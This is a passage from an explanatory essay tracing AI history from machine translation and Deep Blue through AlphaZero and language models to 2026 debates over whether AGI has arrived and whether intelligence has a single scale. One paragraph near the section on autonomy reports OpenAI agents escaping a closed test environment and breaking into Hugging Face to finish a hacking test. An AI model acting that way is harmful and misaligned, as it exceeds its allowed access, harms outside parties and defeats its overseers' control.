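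Machine translation was the clearest case. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, observed that researchers had quickly solved many difficulties and took this to mean that a working system was close. But they had solved the easy ones, and the few that remained were very hard. For instance, a program could look up each word in a dictionary, but it could not use the context to choose between two meanings. In 1966 an official committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the government stopped paying for it.

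Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the first-step fallacy. People commit it when they treat success with a simple system as the first step towards an intelligent machine, without evidence that the remaining steps lie in the same direction. Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

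The fallacy concerns only what an early success proves, so Dreyfus needed a separate argument that the methods of his day would fail. He argued that a chess player first notices, from the look of the whole board, that some area is promising, and then works through the possible moves there. Programs could do only the second step, and the number of possible sequences of moves grows so fast that he expected them to get stuck. He thought everyday language was completely beyond digital computers, because understanding a sentence depends on a context that nobody can spell out in full.

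Dreyfus was wrong about chess. A program from MIT beat him in 1967, and later programs overcame much of the growth in possible moves with faster machines and better ways of discarding bad ones. Muehlhauser nevertheless judges his criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer following explicit, hand-written rules. The distinction matters a great deal now because frontier models run on digital computers and translate well, but follow no hand-written rules. They are closer to the machine that Claude Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, suggested in 1961 in a passage that Dreyfus quoted with approval. It would work with patterns and vague similarities, and no single component would have a simple job of its own.

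### Moravec's paradox

Dreyfus thought programs were failing at what people do without effort, and robots soon provided a more dramatic example. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that their reasoning programs could act in the world. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students. He wrote that the best robot programs did much worse than a six-month-old baby. They took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

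Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines can do well at some tasks people find hard and badly at some they find easy. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, and people do both so well that they do not notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad at it, so a machine can beat them without being very good. By 1962, Good had reached a similar idea, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which could not play checkers. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times as much as the lizard, but one with the baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than that.

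If Moravec is right, a win at chess is much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. Somebody who plays chess well can also recognise a face and cross a road, because everybody can, but a chess program can do neither. People who take a machine's victory as proof of general ability are probably relying, without noticing, on what they know about human players.

Robots still fit Moravec's paradox to some extent. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that speakers at a conference that December said humanoid robots can do backflips but many struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. In 2026 Epoch AI noted that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow a script or have a human operator. But the paradox is less reliable as a general law. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that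 the evidence for it is flaky because the result depends on which tasks one compares. Adding two numbers is easy for both people and machines, and for most of AI's history proving the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach for both. People leave out such examples when they illustrate the paradox. Narayanan also warns that simple rules about which tasks will be hard for AI have produced both alarm and false comfort.

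### How Deep Blue beat Kasparov

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in New York in May 1997, by three and a half points to two and a half. It chose its moves by looking ahead and scoring positions, as Samuel's checkers program had, and differed mainly in scale. Its 480 chips, which IBM had designed specially for chess, together examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. The search usually covered at least six moves by each side, and went much deeper along lines involving checks, captures or threats.

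The chips scored each position on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king or whether a rook had a clear line up the board. The engineers set most of the features' weights by hand, with advice from chess grandmasters. When a grandmaster noticed that the machine undervalued some kind of position, the engineers adjusted the weights between games. Grandmasters also prepared its opening moves, and a database gave it perfect play in many endings with only a few pieces left.

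Deep Blue's chips could generate only chess moves, and its 8,000 features measured only chess positions, so it could not have played checkers without new hardware and a new scoring formula. IBM's engineers did apply what they had learned about parallel computing to other machines, but the engineers made that transfer, not Deep Blue. Deep Blue fulfilled Simon's first prediction but undermined the reason for the prediction, because its builders had reached championship chess without creating general intelligence.

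### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned to play

Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. Strong players often say a move looks right without being able to explain why, much as in the first half of Dreyfus's account of chess.

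DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to learn that kind of judgment. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned from these games to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a match, a tree search used the first network to choose which moves to examine. It evaluated the resulting positions with the second network and with quick simulated games played to the end. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

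The next versions did without human games. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. At the end of that year DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It learned as follows:

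1. A single neural network, which starts with random weights, receives a board position. It gives a probability to each legal move and estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A tree search refines these first guesses by looking ahead several hundred times before each move. It tends to examine moves that the network favours, moves that have turned out well so far and moves that it has neglected.
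3. The program usually plays a move that the search has examined often. It continues in this way, playing both sides, until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better games to learn from.

At each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest value of this sum:

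Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found so far for that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has examined moves from this position, and n is the number of times it has examined that move. The constant c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose that c is 1 and the search has looked at moves from a position 100 times. Move A has an average result of 0.5 after 60 looks, and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, so its sum is about 0.52. Move B has an average of 0.3 after 9 looks, but the network gave it a probability of 0.4, so its sum is 0.7. The search therefore tries B next. If ten more looks leave B's average at 0.3, its sum falls to about 0.51, and the search goes back to A.

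AlphaZero's training used Samuel's principle that looking ahead gives a better estimate than an initial evaluation and can therefore correct it. Its initial evaluations were far richer than those from Samuel's weighted list of features, and it had to learn for itself what mattered on the board. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess engine. In a 1,000-game match it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so most of its advantage must have come from choosing better which positions to examine.

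DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games, starting from random weights every time, although AlphaZero is often described as a single program that mastered all three. The chess network could not have made a legal move in Go, and nothing it had learned about chess helped the Go network. DeepMind's researchers reused the method, but for each game they had to supply the rules and a way of representing the board and moves.

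The method also has limits. Self-play works because the rules of a game specify exactly what each move does and who has won, so the program can generate as much training data as its developers want. Hospitals and elections have no such rules. AlphaZero is still better evidence than Deep Blue for people who worry about narrow systems. Chess specialists worked for years to build Deep Blue, whereas AlphaZero's method could produce a superhuman player of a new game in hours or days. Outperforming people in one domain after another had become much easier, provided the problems had exact rules and a clear score.

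### The return of the general goal

By the time of Deep Blue, most AI researchers had stopped trying to build a general intelligence. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on an early mobile robot at Stanford, wrote in 1995 that the field had turned from general problem solvers to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because general systems were so hard to build. These expert systems applied rules collected from human specialists, and they could be so profitable that companies had little reason to care whether they could do anything else. Muehlhauser cites one that configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year by 1986.

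Nilsson wanted the field to return to its original aim. In 2005 he proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He recommended building systems that could learn new jobs, as people do, instead of writing a separate program for each. John McCarthy, the first of the Dartmouth proposers, made a similar plea in a 2007 article, complaining that the demand for useful results had led many researchers to redefine AI in ways that left the hardest parts to people. He still thought human-level AI was possible, but said it needed new ideas and might take five or 500 years.

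The term "artificial general intelligence" gave this older aim a new name. It first appeared in Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, where he worried about the danger of an arms race. Goertzel and Legg wanted a label for research that most of their colleagues had abandoned. Their term spread through a book Goertzel co-edited in 2007 and a conference series that began in 2008.

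Legg then pursued the same aim at DeepMind, which he founded in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Their stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. They used games to develop general methods, much as the early chess researchers had, but DeepMind judged its methods by how many games they could learn, which at least partly answers the first-step objection.

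OpenAI, founded in 2015, set out its goal in a charter in April 2018. It would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. OpenAI was evidently worried about a race, and promised that if another project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which is fairly close to Nilsson's test of ordinary jobs. Sixty-three years after the Dartmouth proposal, well-funded companies were again pursuing general intelligence, and this time they discussed the risks in their founding documents.

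### Language models

OpenAI's most important step towards that goal came from predicting text. In 2019 it released GPT-2, a neural network that had learned only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, on millions of web pages. Without further training it could try to translate text, summarise articles and answer questions about a passage, because the web contains examples of all of these. It did most of these tasks badly, and its summaries were hardly better than sentences picked at random from the article.

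GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times as large. A user could put a few examples of a new task in the input, and the model would often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Earlier systems had excelled at one task before anyone tried to widen their range, but language models could do many tasks before they excelled at any. GPT-3 could write a passable news article, translate from French and answer trivia questions, but it was unreliable at arithmetic that a child can do. It got nearly every sum of two-digit numbers right, about 80% of sums with three digits and only 9% with five. Language models came to excel later, and unevenly, when developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method much closer to the way AlphaZero learned.

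## The view that AI is already generally intelligent

By early 2026, language models did well at so many kinds of task that some academics thought they had reached the founders' goal. Four of them, from philosophy of science, computer science, linguistics and data science, made this case in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that insofar as individual people have general intelligence, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have it too.

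### Breadth, depth and three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They then look at how many domains a system can work in and how well it does in each. They admit that any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy news site's discussion of their comment, quotes two of these cases: people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it "despite superhuman ability at calculations".

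The definition is less demanding than it looks. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, explains that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, as experts do in their own subjects, and be hopeless at some things, as everyone is. It can also work quite differently from a human brain. It does not have to outperform people, which would make it superintelligent, and Chen complains that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

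The evidence comes in three tiers. The easiest is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a person took the model for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that the models available in February had met the first two tiers, and they did not require the third because so few people would meet it.

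AI proofs, above all that of the Riemann hypothesis, have since gone a long way towards meeting the superhuman tier in mathematics. They add less to the case than one might expect because, by the paper's own reasoning, a machine that excelled only at mathematics would not be generally intelligent. The claim still depends on how broad the expert-level evidence is.

### Judging intelligence from behaviour

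Chen and colleagues move from this evidence to their conclusion by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what one has observed. People judge whether a colleague understands a problem in the same way, by listening to her talk about it and seeing whether she can solve it, without looking inside her head. Chen and colleagues want machines to be judged like this too. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates. They accuse sceptics who always predict failure just beyond what models can currently do of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

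The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, thought this left out relevant evidence. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit. Similarly, engineers have spent years making machines whose output resembles human writing, so good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine. Maudlin also used the old example of a table that lists a suitable answer to every possible input, which could pass any text-based test without being intelligent.

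The table does show that intelligence cannot be defined by behaviour. But it is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour. Maudlin grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so it is not a serious rival explanation of how an actual model solves a new problem.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, proposed a rival explanation based on the models' actual mechanism. Engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without any understanding. On this view, evidence of general intelligence would have to be behaviour that the mechanism alone could not explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since everything a computer does follows from how it works. Engineers also don't know the mechanism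 in much detail. Leon Bergen, the linguist who co-wrote the comment, says in Johnson's article that researchers have no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

The comment answers ten objections, some very briefly. One is that language models hallucinate, or make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that models do this less than they used to, and that people also confidently assert false memories. This reply seems right but incomplete. A reader on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a language model's errors are much harder to predict.

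Another objection is that a child learns a concept from a few examples, while a model needs vast amounts of data. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a year. This reply works for skills a model already has, but less well for general intelligence. General intelligence includes doing well at unfamiliar tasks, which come with few examples to learn from.

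Chen and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence needs a body with the example of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. Daniel Story, another reader, found this hard to reconcile with their starting definition, because controlling a body is arguably one of the cognitive tasks that people can do.

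*Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues' comment, criticizes its shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence", though the comment distinguishes the two, so readers told that AGI has arrived may believe something much stronger than the evidence was meant to support.

### The claims of Altman, Musk and Wang

Heads of AI companies made the stronger claim later in the year. "We're now, like, in the singularity", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The singularity is a supposed point at which AI-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had said a few weeks earlier that it had arrived. On November 22, two days after the Riemann proof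 was announced, he wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. Alexandr Wang of Meta published his post on superintelligence the same day. Altman and Wang mix what they think has happened with what they expect, and the table separates the two.

| Who, in 2026 | What has happened | What will happen |
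|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February | Language models have reached human-level general intelligence | No forecast |
| Altman, July | The singularity has begun | It will be "hugely positive" for the world |
| Musk, November | Superintelligence and the singularity have arrived | No forecast in the post |
| Wang, November | AI has nearly solved coding, has powerful hacking skills and no longer lacks intelligence | AI will probably far outperform the best people in nearly every field, and will automate AI research |

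Altman's claim is milder than it sounds. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) links it to a 2025 essay in which he described a gradual change as AI takes on more research and coding. The article also cautions that he did not say OpenAI had built AGI. According to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*, he has also predicted that AI would surpass people in most fields by 2030, which suggests he does not think it has already done so.

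Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, as The Week reported in *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that August. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in the same article that none of the executives had defined what they meant. Musk didn't define what he meant in his November announcement either, and he gave no argument for it.

Raj (2026) relates Wang's argument in *Superintelligence is arriving*. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. Wang thinks those problems already required far more intellectual ability than most engineers and business people need in their daily work, so models that still could not do that work must have lacked something else, such as knowledge of the field and its context. In Wang's view, two years of progress on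 these gaps then gave the models their present skill at coding, computer security and acting as agents.

Alexandr Wang thinks the Riemann hypothesis may be the hardest problem people have ever set themselves. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as saying that many physicists would consider the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. He considers AI research easier than the Riemann hypothesis too, and concludes that models will be intelligent enough to automate all of it. He says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he presumably means connecting models to the tools and data a job requires.

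The proof came from a competitor, so Meta's AI chief was not promoting his own product. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* notes that Meta's models were behind those of its rivals.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a machine able to do the hardest task is intelligent enough for all the easier ones. That is true of people more often than of machines, as Moravec's paradox shows. Yudkowsky drew a narrower conclusion from the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky is no less worried than Wang, because he counts AI research as testable, but he does not assume that AI can therefore do everything easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

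Wang may also be wrong to treat the know-how that AI still lacks as minor. The newsletter Turing Post describes ASI-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of sixty research projects in eleven sciences, which measures how AI systems perform as they are given less and less help. Scores fell sharply when the systems no longer had a written procedure to follow, and taking away further help made little difference. Working out the procedure is a large part of what makes a scientist intelligent, so if models cannot do it reliably, the know-how they lack makes up most of a scientist's job.

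### The reply of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

In the most detailed reply to Chen and colleagues, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse them of changing the definition of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and early writers on AGI also emphasized flexibility and transfer to new situations. Success on a fixed set of tests is different, and may not continue when conditions change even modestly. Medical models, for example, can still answer test questions correctly when researchers withhold key information, but become unstable after small changes, so they have evidently learned something about the test rather than about the patient.

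Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to judging intelligence by behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The pigeons could then sort new photographs, but nobody concludes that they could reason flexibly about people. Similar behaviour can come from different processes, and the difference may show only when conditions change.

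Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, found such a difference in a 2025 study in which they asked language models and people to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even if the input explicitly flagged the uncertainty. This bears on the comment's reply about hallucination because it suggests that people and models handle the risk of error differently, even where they make equally many errors.

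Their argument about mathematics has aged worst. Early in the year, models had solved some of the many open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed this mainly to fast search and the recombination of existing techniques, and added that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis, however, is well known. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people prize such problems because a solution should need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In October, 35 days before the proof, Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a date for solving it.

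Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, says he chose the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on an older argument about a related problem, so a sceptic could still call it recombination, but most human mathematics would then count as recombination too.

Their claim that models depend heavily on people to frame tasks and correct errors also needs qualifying. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz reports that a single model attempted about 4,000 problems that October, mostly from one prompt each, and produced 722 manuscripts. It used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. People still chose the problems, but after that the model needed very little help, at least in mathematics.

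The reply's economic evidence was already old in February. The two analyses it cites of how much of people's jobs AI can do date from 2023, when models were far weaker. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which cannot be checked yet.

The objections about novelty and unlike processes have held up better, because a proof has an exact test of success and most work does not. Claude was also overconfident. Mowshowitz reports that when asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters also did badly. A week before the proof was announced, they still expected one around 2035. But a good mathematician who had no idea when the proof would come might have hesitated to criticize others for guessing 1%.

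### *A Definition of AGI* and its scores

Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tries to quantify the gap between models and people. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include people who disagree about much else, such as Marcus, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

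"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. The paper leaves out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch. Each of the ten remaining abilities is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI under this definition.

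| Ability | An example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
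| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall what a conversation yesterday was about | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
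| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. A model's weights do not change while people use it, so the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves notes for it. In August 2026, Bostrom compared using current AI to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

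Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores in October 2025, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used them thirteen months later. A new round of testing would probably raise the total, but the Riemann proof could not, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, since they were measuring the range of an educated adult and used equal weights to reward breadth. Their score is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a system might be in its best domain.

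The equal weights also make the total hard to interpret. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90% but could not learn a new job from one day to the next. A reader on Daily Nous compared the models' deficits to those of people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory, and did not think they rule out general intelligence. Chen and colleagues could easily accept that comparison, because they ask only whether a model has what some individual people have. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare models with a healthy, well-educated adult, and many ordinary adults would score below 100% because of the calculus questions alone.

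So even when people agree about what a model can do, it can be generally intelligent by the first definition and little more than halfway to AGI by the second. People do disagree about how well models cope with unfamiliar work, and how well they cope affects what people can safely ask them to do.

### Intelligence without autonomy

Chen and colleagues call their conclusion a wake-up call, but it is little evidence of danger by itself. One objection they answer is that language models lack agency. They concede that models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task, but reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as answering accurately but only when asked.

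An oracle of that kind could still do harm through the people who consult it, but it would not pursue goals of its own. If Chen and colleagues are right, winning at many tasks could show that an AI is more capable in general, but it would take a separate argument to show that the AI is dangerous. Will Conner, another reader on Daily Nous, rejected their reply. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. It is harder to show that today's models meet this stricter definition, but a machine that did meet it would be much closer to being dangerous.

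The four authors do not find the oracle reassuring. One of them, David Danks, says in Johnson's article that developers are building systems that can affect the world dramatically "without being mediated through a human". OpenAI's agents demonstrated this in July when, during a test of their hacking skills, they escaped from a closed environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them complete the test. They did harm without inventing a goal of their own, because people had given them one and they had enough freedom to choose a harmful way of reaching it.

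Altman and Wang agree that AI is becoming vastly more capable but draw opposite conclusions about the danger. Altman expects the singularity to be wonderful. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of machines that improve themselves without constraint, though he also says the industry can choose another path. Marcus, who thinks neither man is describing the present, says people can still shut the systems off and that greed is the main reason they don't. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro worry about a different danger. If people believe AI is generally intelligent when it isn't, hospitals or governments might give authority to systems whose judgment fails as soon as conditions change.

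## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where a well-educated adult scores 100%. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that any such scale is an artificial construct, because intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to rank very different minds from less to more intelligent. If they are right, better evidence cannot settle whether an AI that beats people at a task is more capable in general, because "more capable in general" may have no definite meaning.

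### Why the weights are arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. A system can do well with some of the many kinds and badly with others. To give it a single score, someone has to sort tasks into types, weight each type and choose a formula for combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that for any set of these choices, there is another about as plausible that gives a very different score.

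A small example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics, 70 in computer security and 20 in everyday planning, while system B scores 50, 60 and 80. Only the weights change in the table.

| Weights | A's total | B's total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each domain | 60 | 63.3 | B |
| Mathematics 50%, security 30%, planning 20% | 70 | 59 | A |
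| Mathematics 20%, security 30%, planning 50% | 49 | 68 | B |
| One quarter each for algebra, geometry, security and planning | 67.5 | 60 | A |

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the domains are divided, as the last row shows. If each system does as well at algebra and at geometry as it does at mathematics as a whole, listing the two as separate domains is enough to put A ahead.

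But the choice of weights matters only when each system is better at something. A third system with scores of 95, 75 and 85 would beat both A and B under any weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar comparison when they call chess machines and self-driving cars narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". Their proposal to drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence seems to go too far, because Bostrom's superintelligence, which is better than people in practically every field, would rank above people under almost any weights. The weights would also matter less if abilities rose and fell together. AI models' benchmark scores tend to do so, which is the main evidence against the view that intelligence has no single scale.

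Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, though they cannot spell. People have a small working memory, read slowly and soon lose skills they do not practise, but tests of general intelligence rarely give these limits much weight. It is also unclear which abilities should count. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet it may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, made a similar point in August, when Altman and Musk were announcing the singularity. The Week quotes Riemer and Peter as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

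### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider. In a forthcoming paper, she describes "savant systems", which far exceed people in some abilities and fall well short of them in others. She counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini among them. These have a much wider range than a chess engine but have struggled with things as basic as counting. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine that nobody could tell from a normal person by its behaviour on ordinary mental tasks. For a chatbot to meet that standard, its developers would have to fix its weaknesses and also make it worse at whatever it does better than people.

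The name comes from savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has one extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date. Many autistic people object to the label because of the stereotypes attached to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add their own term, "strange intelligence", for intelligence that works very differently from a typical person's. Strangeness is a matter of degree and depends on who is comparing. An octopus is stranger to people than a dog is, but it shares with people a body and the need to find food, which AI lacks.

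A strange intelligence can be uneven within a single domain as well as between domains. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, but researchers can make them fail by altering a picture so slightly that people see no difference. Gary Marcus and others took such failures as evidence that the programs' learning was superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. The comparison is fair as far as intelligence goes, but such errors can still cause serious harm.

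### Are people general?

Some AI researchers go further and deny that people have general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, 2026) uses Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, as its main example. Programmers can now write a much stronger player without great difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Like Moravec, they credit evolution for what people do well, and they think people seem general to themselves because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

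Demis Hassabis disputed this in December 2025, and Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. In his view, a brain is general because, like the abstract computer Turing described, it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is that kind of computer. They reply that even if it is, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

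Both sides have a point, but they measure people against different things. With unlimited paper and many lifetimes, Carlsen could work through a chess engine's calculations by hand, but that would not help him in a match. On the other hand, most of the possible problems that Goldfeder and colleagues count have no pattern and no use. Failing at them is hardly a limitation, and any machine would also fail at nearly all of them.

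Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a goal for the field. A system with it could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system picks up new skills, since no list of tests could be complete. But somebody must still decide which tasks count and by how much, because one system might learn chemistry in a day and bookkeeping in a year, and another the reverse. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the goal to tasks with "utility" but do not define that word.

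They also expect specialised AI to outperform general AI. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method is best for every problem, and training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. They write that the AI that folds proteins should therefore not be the AI that folds laundry. The Riemann proof is a problem for this prediction because it came from Claude, a general-purpose model. They could answer that a general model may contain specialised parts, which their paper allows, but that would make the prediction hard to test.

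### The Legg–Hutter measure

The most serious attempt at a single scale comes from Shane Legg, before he co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
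- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It includes the goal, because it determines when the agent receives a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, as long as the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
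- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

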